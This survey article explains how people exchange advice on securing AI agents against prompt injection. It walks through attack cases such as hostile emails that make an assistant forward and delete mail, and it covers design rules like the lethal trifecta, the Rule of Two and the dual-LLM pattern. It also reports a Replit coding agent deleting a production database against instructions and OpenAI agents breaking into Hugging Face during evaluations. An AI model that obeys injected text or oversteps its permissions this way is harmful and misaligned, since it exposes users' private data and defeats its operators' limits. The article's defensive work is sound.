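# How Developers and Security Researchers Share Practices for Securing AI Agents

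## AI agents, why they are hard to secure, and who exchanges advice

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code, searching files or sending messages. People who build agents and reviewers who check their security learn practices from blogs, forums, conference talks, community guides, open-source projects, vulnerability reports and government documents. A practice here means a measure that a team can repeat, such as limiting which files an agent can open. Much of the advice they exchange concerns prompt injection, in which text gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions.

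### How an agent works

The word "agent" stayed vague for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison recalled collecting 211 definitions on Twitter before he settled on one he could use, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers systems that combine at least one generative model with "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. It excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

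*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's loop into six steps. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the morning's mail from an assistant that can read their email, search their files and send messages on their behalf. The scaffolding passes the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. In two optional steps, the scaffolding adds material from a database and the model writes out some reasoning. The model then produces a tool call, which is text that gives the name of a tool and some parameters, such as "fetch unread messages since midnight". The model can't run the call itself, so the scaffolding runs it against the mail account and adds the full text of the emails to the context, the running record that the model works from. The model then uses this longer record to write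 another tool call or a final answer.

Products like this are on the market. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page for its Claude models, describes an assistant that reads Gmail, searches Google Drive, and sends, replies to and forwards mail. By default, it asks for approval each time it sends mail, but on business plans the account owner decides whether members may turn off these requests. The sending feature is recent; Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* reported it in August 2026.

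### What a hostile email can do

In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) describes the attack on a prototype of this kind. Someone sends the user an email whose text tells the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an outside address, then delete them along with the email itself. When the user asks for a summary, the scaffolding fetches the mail and adds the attacker's text to the model's context, a few lines below the user's request. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, its next tool call forwards private mail under the user's own login. The mail service receives a valid request from an authorised account, and no code has malfunctioned. The user may not notice the instruction, since an attacker can write it in white text on a white background, as Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* notes. An injection placed in content the agent reads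 is called indirect, a term Willison credits to Kai Greshake's team.

Researchers have since found the same flaw in commercial products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which one crafted email could extract data without the victim clicking anything. In January, Willison (2026) passed on a report about the email assistant Superhuman AI. When asked to summarise recent mail, the assistant submitted the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. The company fixed the flaw. An approval prompt before sending email would probably not have helped, because the data left when an image loaded, not in an outgoing email. The danger therefore depends on whether the agent has any way to communicate externally, not just whether it can send messages. Willison uses this broader wording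 in his "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a much older flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input to the database separately so that the input is never executed. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but seven months later he added a note calling it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

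In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explained that a database handles instructions and data separately, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model instead predicts the next token (a fragment of a word) from a single sequence that contains both. Developers label the system prompt, user input and tool results within that sequence. The labels help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they don't create a hard security boundary.

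Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to identify a text's label from a model's internal activity. They used the same training text under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label itself. When the researchers then tested text whose style and label disagreed, the classifiers' results followed the style. In one conversation, passages written like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85%, whether they were labelled correctly or as user input. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

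In a separate test in the same paper, plain injected commands succeeded in only 0–2% of runs on all models but one. Text that imitated a more trusted source succeeded in 56–70% of runs. The models seem to have learned from training to refuse familiar attacks, but not to recognise where text comes from. The newest models in the attack tests were from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released in 2025, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

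No one knows yet whether the gap can ever be closed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared space without enforced separation. David C says only that the gap "may never" be closed. If the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prevention in that class of models, and it includes no figure for how often attacks succeed. The dispute changes little for builders because attackers can keep trying, a point Willison made in 2023 about filters that stop 95% of attacks.

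Even with better labels, agents would still be hard to secure because users often want them to follow what they read. Someone who tells the assistant "do what Amy asks in her email" has turned Amy's email into an instruction. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and tested eight defences with them in mind. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once, and many that do well on existing benchmarks do so by suppressing content that realistic tasks depend on.

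### Limits outside the model

Researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security outfits argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that if nobody can count on the model to refuse, the limits have to be placed outside it. They recommend treating the model the way an operating system treats a program it does not trust. This requires enforced controls, which are limits that software outside the model applies whatever the model decides. A mail gateway that rejects outside addresses is an enforced control, but a line in the system prompt forbidding the assistant to forward mail outside the company is not. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports similar guidance from Amazon's cloud division AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training body. The two organizations advise that an agent acting for a user should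 not be able to fetch a record that the user could not open through the normal application.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, so an assistant that only summarises mail should not have the tool for sending it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Sandboxes matter most for agents that run code. They help less with the email assistant, because its most harmful action would go through a mail account it is allowed to use.

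Enforced controls also miss risks that nobody anticipated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not for one network command that looked harmless, and an injected instruction could use that command to send out secrets. Enforced controls matter even when there is no attacker. In 2025, a coding assistant at the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

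The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting agents to tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. One server might give the email assistant access to its mailbox, and another might let it search files. An instruction file is a text file in a code repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells a coding agent how to work. The model receives the file as text, like the rest of its input, so the file can guide the agent but cannot enforce anything, and anyone who can edit it can try to steer the agent.

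### From a name to an incident record, 2022–2026

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a single line of input made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon a translation task. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. Willison (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that he "and others independently coined" the term. Most early cases were absurd. In one, strangers got a recruitment firm's Twitter bot to make threats.

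Tools increased the security risks. By April 2023, Willison was worried about the growing number of ways to combine plugins that were safe enough alone. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, published on 25 November 2024, announced a single protocol to replace the custom connection for each data source, which made combinations much easier to build.

Guides specific to agents followed in 2025, including the first edition of a report on agent security by the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a volunteer organisation that has long published lists of software risks. Help Net Security compared the editions and found that the 2025 report listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cited known vulnerabilities, vendors' notices and breach reports for nearly every category. Agent use had also spread by then, especially in programming, and 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP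 tracked were coding agents. Incidents in 2026 included a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package on which dozens of agent frameworks depend, and a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during internal evaluations.

### Who shares advice, and what they get for it

Agent builders share practices because they need answers. Willison said in 2023 that the projects he most wanted to build lost their appeal if he could not protect them. Publishing a partial solution is an easy way to have it tested. For example, when Goodside suggested a defence based on quoting the input, another developer, Brian Mastenbrook, soon found a way around it, and Willison recorded both the defence and the workaround in the same post.

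Security researchers earn credit and sometimes a publication. Aim Labs reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its account in June, once a fix was out (Willison, 2025). Reddy and Gujral, at George Washington University, then wrote an academic case study of it. The NCSC post ends with thanks to another researcher, Johann Rehberger, so private conversation evidently informs official advice too.

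Security vendors and infrastructure companies tend to mention their own products in their advice. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends software that checks every tool call against a policy, and names both Cedar, which AWS developed, and the independent Open Policy Agent. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of testing by the company's own attack team, and names both NVIDIA's OpenShell and Docker as sandboxes. These mentions don't make the advice wrong. A reasonable test of vendor advice is whether readers can follow it without buying the vendor's product, and in both cases they can.

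AI laboratories want their models to be useful and trusted. Anthropic invited outsiders to contribute MCP servers, and each server they write extends what Claude can do. The visible benefit for volunteer projects such as OWASP is influence. For example, the NCSC post cites OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models.

To fill gaps in its information, NIST asked developers, deployers and security researchers how mature the available controls are, how widely teams have adopted existing guidelines, and what hinders adoption. It said it may use the answers in its evaluations and technical guidelines. The NCSC is more concerned with preventing breaches. It took a decade of compromises to bring SQL injection under control, and David C of the NCSC fears a similar wave if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

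### Norm, guide, standard and duty

The same advice can carry different weight depending on where it appears. In a conversation on X, Willison and Baibhav Bista agreed on a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. At that stage the rule was at most an informal norm, which practitioners may come to expect one another to follow. No organization had issued it, and there was no way to certify that anyone complied.

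David C repeated the rule in the NCSC post, which made it part of a guide, meaning a published document that gives security advice or lists risks. Nobody has to follow a guide, even one from a government agency, unless a law or contract requires it. For example, a company can make a guide binding between itself and a supplier by writing it into their contract.

The NCSC post aligns its steps with TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI. TS 104 223 is a technical standard, meaning a specification that a recognised body formally adopts and that is precise enough for a buyer or auditor to check a product against. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. People also use "standard" more loosely. Anthropic called MCP an "open standard" when it released it, meaning a specification that anyone may implement. A server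 can conform to MCP and still be malicious.

A legal duty is an obligation that the state can enforce. Help Net Security lists reporting deadlines as examples: four hours for major incidents under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance; 24 hours for an early warning under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive; and 15 days under California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models. Good sandboxing is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting these deadlines.

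## Following the discussion on blogs, forums, chat groups and at conferences

People often discuss security practices before anyone puts them in a guide, as happened on X with the rule about lowering a model's privileges. Builders who want advice that early have to follow blogs, forums, chat groups and conferences. Some of these leave a public record that is still searchable years later, while others leave almost no record.

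### Blogs and newsletters

Researchers' blogs are a good place to start because a researcher can publish within hours and add to the post later, as Willison did with his post naming prompt injection. Johann Rehberger, whom the NCSC thanked, writes about attacks on AI products on his blog Embrace the Red. Posts about a flaw in a named product take longer because researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing, as Aim Labs did with the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw.

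A blog's weakness is that one person chooses the subjects, and often nobody checks the result in public. Newcomers also need a way to sort what they find. Bruce Schneier has blogged about security since 2004, and his *AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) divides the field into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI. Protecting an email assistant from a hostile message is security of AI, while using an agent to hunt for bugs in other software is security with AI. Both are called "AI security", so a builder who searches for that phrase will have to skip many irrelevant results.

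Newsletters save people from following dozens of blogs, but the news arrives later and someone else selects it. Clint Gibler's tl;dr sec covers security in general, including agents. Gibler also meets readers in person. *Unprompted Scholarship 2026*, a page from the venture capital firm Decibel, lists a March meetup where he and fellow newsletter writer Daniel Miessler hosted short talks and demonstrations of agents.

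Some newsletters come from vendors. Snyk's *Welcome to the AI Security Engineers Community!* offers a free weekly newsletter, a Reddit forum called r/AiSecEng and local meetups, and invites Snyk's customers to become "ambassadors". Snyk sells security tools to developers, so its choice of topics will probably favour problems that such tools can solve.

### Hacker News, Reddit and Stack Overflow

Forum users can react to news within minutes, and their old threads usually stay public. Hacker News users share links and argue about them, while Reddit is a collection of separate communities. Stack Overflow is for specific programming questions, and the person who asks can mark one answer as accepted.

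In *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026) compared how people on Reddit, Hacker News and Stack Overflow discussed the security of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In May 2025 they collected 14,253 comments about Copilot and narrowed them to 3,360 by searching for 266 security terms. They read all the remaining comments from Hacker News and Stack Overflow. Reddit had too many to read, so they searched its comments again for six words that had worked well on the other two sites, such as "leak" and "trust", and read only the matches. This left 383 relevant comments from June 2021 to March 2025: 193 from Reddit, 170 from Hacker News and 20 from Stack Overflow.

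That is 4.6% of the Copilot comments collected from Hacker News, 2.3% from Reddit and 0.9% from Stack Overflow. The Reddit figure is probably too low, because the second search missed any comment that used none of the six words. The Stack Overflow figure fits earlier research, which found that security makes up a small part of the site's traffic.

The style of discussion differed more between platforms than the numbers did. Hacker News users often cited research or news reports, and they discussed attacks such as planting bad code where Copilot would learn from it. Stack Overflow users posted corrected code with a short explanation, in a mostly neutral tone. Reddit users mixed technical criticism with opinion and personal stories. One wrote that a workplace had banned Copilot after endless bug fixing, a claim that may well be true but can't be checked.

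The paper's breakdown of individual concerns by site is harder to trust. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say worries about training data are more common on Reddit than on Hacker News, but they report 41% for Reddit and 45% for Hacker News.

The comparison can help a builder decide where to ask a question, but it contains little about agents. The researchers describe Copilot as a tool that suggests code for the programmer to accept or reject. People worried that it would leak or copy training data, suggest insecure code, break licences and make programmers careless. Prompt injection came up less often, and none of the four main concerns was about what a tool should be allowed to do by itself.

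*What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (Asgari, Panichella and colleagues, 2025) draws on Stack Overflow posts under 15 agent-related tags and 64,098 issues (bug reports or requests from users) from 18 widely used agent projects on GitHub. Software sorted the posts into topics by shared words, and the researchers checked samples of 343 posts and 382 issues by hand.

They grouped the problems into five families:

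- installing software and managing the packages it depends on
- retrieving documents and giving agents a memory
- controlling the order in which an agent's steps run
- getting models and tools to exchange data in the right form
- keeping agents running reliably

Builders may still discuss security even though it isn't one of the families. The sorting method groups posts by similar vocabulary, so a question about an agent's file permissions could easily end up among the installation problems. The findings are more useful as a guide to which questions get answered. Those about installation and prompting tend to get quick answers, while those about retrieval and the control of steps are answered more slowly, and often not at all.

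Answers on Stack Overflow may be scarcer than Asgari and colleagues suggest. They describe their dataset as 3,191 questions with accepted answers, but at an earlier step they had found only 530 accepted answers for 2,871 questions, or fewer than one in five. Some of the other questions may have had good replies that the person asking never marked as accepted.

Researchers have also studied what agents themselves post on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, but these posts are poor evidence of what human builders do.

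### GitHub issues as an early warning

Issue trackers are valuable because users report problems there as they happen. An attacker once hid a cryptocurrency miner in releases of Ultralytics, a package that many AI projects use. Developers noticed that the published package looked wrong and reported it on GitHub. Developers of projects that depended on it then found the miner in their own applications and opened issues too. The main thread grew to more than 150 interactions as people worked out what had happened and how to limit the damage. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) contrasts this immediate reporting with formal vulnerability databases, where disclosure can take up to 392 days.

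Relevant threads are hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million posts from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Only about 1% contained an explicit security keyword such as "vulnerability", "security" or "CVE". They then trained a classifier on posts they had labelled by hand, and it marked 14% of the collection, or 312,868 posts, as related to security.

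A small hand check supports the higher figure. The researchers read 100 random posts that contained none of the keywords and judged 18 to be about security. The keywords also matched unrelated posts, and only 80 of the 252 matching Hugging Face discussions were about security. An unrelated discussion might match, for example, because a developer had pasted in a log file containing the word "vulnerabilities".

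Part of the gap comes from the broad definition Nguyen and colleagues used, which counted accidental conditions as well as attacks if they harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Incompatible packages were among the most frequent issues, and many builders would call those ordinary bugs. Even so, someone who checks a project by searching its issues for "security" will miss a lot. Searching for symptoms, such as a deleted file or an exposed password, should turn up more. The Copilot study probably missed comments for the same reason, although its list of search terms was much longer.

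The 14% figure covers AI projects in general. The researchers chose projects through models listed on Hugging Face in January 2025, two months after Anthropic released MCP, so many of today's agent tools are absent. They read 753 posts more closely and identified 32 kinds of security issue and 24 kinds of solution. Problems in the models and data often had no concrete fix, which is also true of prompt injection.

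Automated accounts distort issue trackers by posting in bulk, and Nguyen and colleagues had to remove 86,421 posts by 36 bots before they could start. Studies and readers also tend to skew the picture by concentrating on popular projects. Asgari and colleagues, for example, chose most of theirs by GitHub stars. An MCP server with a dozen users may have an empty issue page only because nobody has looked for problems. Issues are public as soon as someone posts them, so an unfixed vulnerability belongs in a private report.

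### Chat groups, mailing lists and private meetings

Chat groups are good for quick questions to people working on the same problem, but outsiders can rarely read the answers later. The OWASP AI Exchange, which publishes a free guide to AI security, has two Slack channels. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us*, one is open to anyone interested and the other only to contributors. The project directs technical questions to GitHub, where they stay public, so latecomers can read those threads but not what contributors discussed in the closed channel. This limit matters more than it would for an ordinary chat group because the project describes its guide as feeding "straight into international standards".

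Discord servers have similar limits. People normally have to join a server to read it, general search engines don't cover most of its messages, and the owner can delete the server. Working groups inside companies are even more closed. Outsiders learn from them only when a company decides to publish, as NVIDIA did with its attack team's lessons, and companies have less reason to publish failures that would embarrass them.

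Some meetings are also invitation-only. In June 2026, 150 security leaders, founders and investors attended one in San Francisco that included a panel on trust and accountability for agents. The organiser's press release, AI Insiders' *When Time to Exploit Hits Zero* (2026), names the panellists and their subject. It also promotes the six startups that presented there, so it is more useful for learning what companies are selling than for learning how people secure agents.

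A mailing list with an open archive avoids most of these problems, since its messages are dated and stay in order. Agent Community, a group for people who work with agents, opened a security list on 3 July 2026. The first message, *Welcome to Security* (Nemethi, 2026), set out a plan to write a checklist for deploying agents securely, organised by type of agent, and later to add a channel for security alerts. Balazs Nemethi, the group's founder, asked subscribers what type of agent they run, which three things they check before it goes live, and which kinds of incident the first checklist should cover.

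Honest answers from a few dozen teams would be useful because the forum studies didn't survey builders about what they check. But the list's opening message offered a plan and no checklist, and the usefulness of a new list depends on the replies it gets. Newcomers can judge any new venue by how recent its latest messages are and how many different people are writing them.

### [un]prompted

Conference talks take longer to reach people than blog posts, but speakers have time to show a working system and answer questions about it. [un]prompted, a conference for people who work on AI security, first took place in San Francisco on 3–4 March 2026. Volunteers from several security events organised it. Security Boulevard's *[un]prompted 2026* names Gadi Evron, chief executive of the security company Knostic, as chair of the call for papers.

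[un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2025) asked for short talks and 25-minute "deep dives" about what had worked or failed in real use. It ruled out product pitches and talks that could have been blog posts. Proposals closed on 29 January, so even the newest material was about a month old when the audience heard it.

Trend Micro, a security company that gave two of the talks, reported nearly 500 proposals. [un]prompted later released every session as a podcast of 58 episodes, which suggests that the organisers accepted roughly one proposal in nine. An attendee who writes as wkandek counted more than 700 people in the room and more than 1,500 online. The recordings are free, so newcomers can now hear the talks too.

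Not all of the talks are about securing agents. Of the six that wkandek singled out, only Nicolas Lidzborski's, on AI security in Gmail and other Google services, was clearly about protecting an AI product. In another, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described using Claude Code to find vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which is security with AI in Schneier's terms. One person's favourites are a poor sample, but the full programme was similarly mixed. Two of its six tracks were about building secure AI systems and attacking them, two were about using AI for attack and defence, and the others covered management and useful tools.

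The organisers asked for more evidence for the second edition, on 27–29 October. Their new call, [un]prompted (2026), told speakers on secure design to explain what security property they wanted, where they enforced it, how they tested it and what got past it. A builder could ask anyone who recommends a practice the same questions. Reviewers first scored proposals without seeing the speakers' names, giving 40% of the score to technical depth and 40% to the quality of the evidence. Accepted speakers also had to rehearse in front of committee members.

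Schneier, who spoke at the October event, described three days of "very dense talks" and thought there were good ones on all three of his topics. The organisers had said they would publish recordings and slides. On 9 November, a commenter on Schneier's post had found a couple of sets of slides but believed the recordings weren't out yet.

Commercial interests remain despite a ban on pitches. Admission cost $850, and Decibel says it and its "community of founders" raised over $100,000 for scholarships, enough for about 117 tickets. Nine security startups made major contributions, and most members of the committee that awards the scholarships founded or work for security companies. The scholarships help people whose employers won't pay, but they also put the donors' names in front of likely customers. In its write-up of the March event, Trend Micro calls its own two talks "standout sessions".

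The Australian conference [un]prompted.au held 24 sessions over two days in 2026 and has published videos of 21 talks. It plans to return in 2027.

### Vendor summits and larger conferences

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, held the AI Agent Security Summit in San Francisco on 27 May 2026. Admission was free, and speakers came from organizations including Amazon, Lyft and Carnegie Mellon University. Zenity's chief technology officer was due to open and close the day, although the company calls the event "community-led". The summit's narrow focus is useful to builders, because nearly every session dealt with agents or with the tools and add-ons that agents use.

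In the announcement, Zenity also promised research in which better-written prompts stopped 100% of moderate attacks and 0% of sophisticated ones, while only a fixed control outside the model remained effective. This is consistent with the argument for enforced controls, but it also suits Zenity, which sells protection for agents. The announcement didn't include who ran the tests, how many attacks they tried or what made an attack sophisticated. The claim is a reason to watch the talk, but readers need those details before they repeat the figures.

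Vendor events can still produce advice that teams can follow without buying a product. Zenity's *What to Learn from the AI Agent Security Summit* quotes Naveed Makhani, who leads AI security products at Google, as saying at the October 2025 summit, "Anything an agent is capable of doing, it can be tricked into doing." A team can act on that by giving its agents fewer tools.

Black Hat and DEF CON, two long-running security conferences in Las Vegas, cover all of computer security and are a good way to learn what worries security teams. *15 AI Security Lessons From Black Hat and Ai4 2026* (Freestone, 2026), which also draws on the AI conference Ai4, reported gaps in agent security, identity controls, software supply chains, monitoring and incident response.

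DEF CON also gives space to small independent projects. In August 2026, Anshumaan Mishra presented a poster in its AI Village on PromptMon, his open-source tool for recording what a model does. It logs the user's prompt, the tools the model tried to use, the information it passed to them and what they returned. It then sends these records to Splunk, which many security teams already use to search their logs. Some visitors cared more about whether PromptMon would fit their existing systems than about how the detection worked. This account comes from Republic World's *Logging the AI*, a flattering profile with no test results, but the code is public, so developers can try it.

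General software conferences reach developers who don't attend security events. At QCon San Francisco in November 2026, Amanda Walker of Google gave a 50-minute session on running existing agents more safely. QCon San Francisco's *Agentic Trust* lists identity and credentials among her main topics and gives the price of a three-day ticket as $3,250. For people who didn't attend, InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that Walker treated agents as an insider risk operating at machine speed. This means a company should plan for an agent as it would for an employee who has legitimate access and might misuse it.

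Access to conference recordings varies. Stanford hosted a conference in June 2026 and lists videos of several talks on its public programme, including one by OpenAI staff on real attacks against agents and one by Google staff on defending office software from indirect prompt injection. The SANS Institute offered video of its April summit only to people who had registered, but others can see an artist's drawings of the talks in *A Visual Summary of SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit 2026*.

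The same people appear at many of these events. Lidzborski spoke at [un]prompted in March and co-wrote the Google talk at Stanford. Schneier gave a keynote on "integrous AI" at the SANS summit and spoke on the same subject at [un]prompted in October. Miessler spoke at [un]prompted, helps award its scholarships and sat on the agent panel at the invitation-only event in June. When speakers at three conferences recommend a practice, it therefore helps to check whether three separate teams have tried it.

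## Applying the design rules that practitioners pass on

Simon Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Agents Rule of Two dominate how practitioners think about agent design, according to Help Net Security. Both rules are short, and a builder can apply either one before writing any code by listing what an agent can read, reach and do. Researchers have worked out longer design patterns for agents that can't do their job within these rules.

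### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three abilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data out

An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text can have it fetch private data and send that data to the attacker. Each item is broader than it first seems. An inbox is private data, but it is also untrusted content because anyone can write to it. Even a link can send data out if the user clicks it.

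As evidence, Willison listed attacks of this type on more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. People who connect their own tools can't count on such a fix, and MCP encourages them to combine servers from different makers. Even a single server can have all three abilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish the private data in a pull request (a proposed code change). Willison advises people who combine tools to avoid having all three abilities together.

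The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can't communicate externally could still delete everything in a mailbox by following instructions in a hostile email.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published its rule on 31 October 2025. It credited Willison and a similarly named rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

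- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session requires human approval of its actions or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

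Meta doesn't define "change state", but its examples include making a reservation, paying a deposit and altering production systems, so its third property is wider than Willison's, which covers only communication that could carry data out. Deleting a mailbox reveals nothing to the attacker, so the Rule of Two covers it but the trifecta doesn't. Meta's second property is also wider, because a payment system can be sensitive even if the agent can't read any secrets in it.

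Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each permitted pair of properties. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's personal details, so the user has to confirm every booking, and the agent can't visit web addresses it made up. A research assistant browses and fills in forms freely, but in a sandboxed browser with no saved logins. A coding agent changes production systems with little human involvement, but software filters everything it reads according to who wrote it. In practice, "removing" a property often means restricting it, as with the travel assistant, which can still book a hotel if the user confirms.

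Meta also allows an agent to swap one pair for another during a session. The agent might browse the web without private data, then lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context at that point, so under Meta's definition the agent must also lose the ability to change anything in those systems.

### Taking one property away from the email assistant

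An assistant that reads, searches and sends mail has all three properties under either rule. The table shows what happens when a builder removes one of them.

| What the builder removes | What changes | What the user loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant opens mail only from approved senders | Summaries of mail from strangers, such as new customers | Write from an approved sender's hijacked account, or get that person to forward hostile text |
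| Private data | The assistant works in a separate mailbox with nothing confidential in it | Help with their real mail | Send phishing messages from that mailbox or delete its contents |
| External communication (enough for the trifecta) | Software blocks sending, outside images and unapproved links | Replies that the assistant sends by itself | Delete or hide mail, or falsify a summary |
| External communication and changes of state (needed for the Rule of Two) | Software also blocks deleting, moving and calendar edits | Automatic filing and scheduling | Falsify a summary |

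Removing untrusted content is harder than it looks in the table, because the restriction has to cover old mail too. An assistant that searches the whole inbox for "Project A" could open a message that a stranger sent last year. Removing private data makes sense for a public enquiries address, but a personal assistant is of little use without it. Most builders will therefore have to restrict what the assistant can send and change.

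They can do this with less loss by allowing some actions under supervision. In Meta's version, the assistant may send mail to trusted recipients without asking, or to anyone once a human has checked the draft. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar assistant and warns against exempting mail to colleagues. The exemption keeps data inside the company, but an attacker could still have the assistant ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The coworker would probably trust the message because it comes from the user's real account. It is safer to require approval for internal mail as well.

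### Willison's objection and Meta's correction

In *New prompt injection papers*, published two days after Meta's post, Willison (2025) called the rule the best practical advice available while no defence against prompt injection was reliable. He particularly liked the addition of "changing state", because the trifecta had left out some of the worst risks.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as three overlapping circles, with the overlap of any two labelled "Safe" and the overlap of all three labelled "Danger". Willison then added a paragraph to his post, and copied it to Hacker News as simonw, pointing out that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. An exception for that pair would fix the error but make the rule less simple.

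A co-author of Meta's post replied that the concern was valid, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The co-author described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection, not a sufficient level of security. They also explained that "sensitive systems" meant any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without access to such systems could change things only where little harm would follow, such as inside a tight sandbox.

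This answers much of Willison's objection, but builders now have to decide which systems are sensitive. The separate mailbox in the table, for example, contains nothing confidential, but it is arguably still sensitive if it can send mail in the company's name. A team that overlooks this could count two properties where Meta would count three.

### Splitting the assistant into two models

Two years before he named the trifecta, Willison proposed a way to build a more capable assistant using two models, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary software controller runs the tool calls and passes material between the two models.

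Suppose that the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model writes a tool call to fetch the email and store it under the name $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it, without showing the text to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model writes a second call, asking the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
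5. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as $VAR2.
6. The privileged model writes an answer that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the answer.

The privileged model receives only the two names, so a hostile instruction in the email can't reach the model that has the tools. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts mail into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the output is exactly one of those categories before passing it to the privileged model.

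Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the assistant less pleasant to use and much more complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The user also still sees the quarantined model's summary, so a hostile email could get that model to encode private text and tell the user to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. The controller also has to block outside images and unapproved links in the summary, since they could leak data too.

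Another weakness arises when the quarantined model supplies a value that a tool will use. For example, if the privileged model needs Bob's address, it might use the quarantined model to find it in a document. Hostile text in the document could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then have the mail sent there without processing the address itself.

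In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a system designed to address a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern. As Willison explains, CaMeL turns the user's command into a series of steps in a language like Python. It then checks the inputs and outputs of each step to make sure data goes only where it should.

### Six patterns and what they cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from universities and companies including IBM and Google, describe the dual-LLM design and five others. All six are meant to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it. The researchers apply the designs to ten example agents and discuss what each would prevent and what drawbacks it would have. They reason from the designs and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

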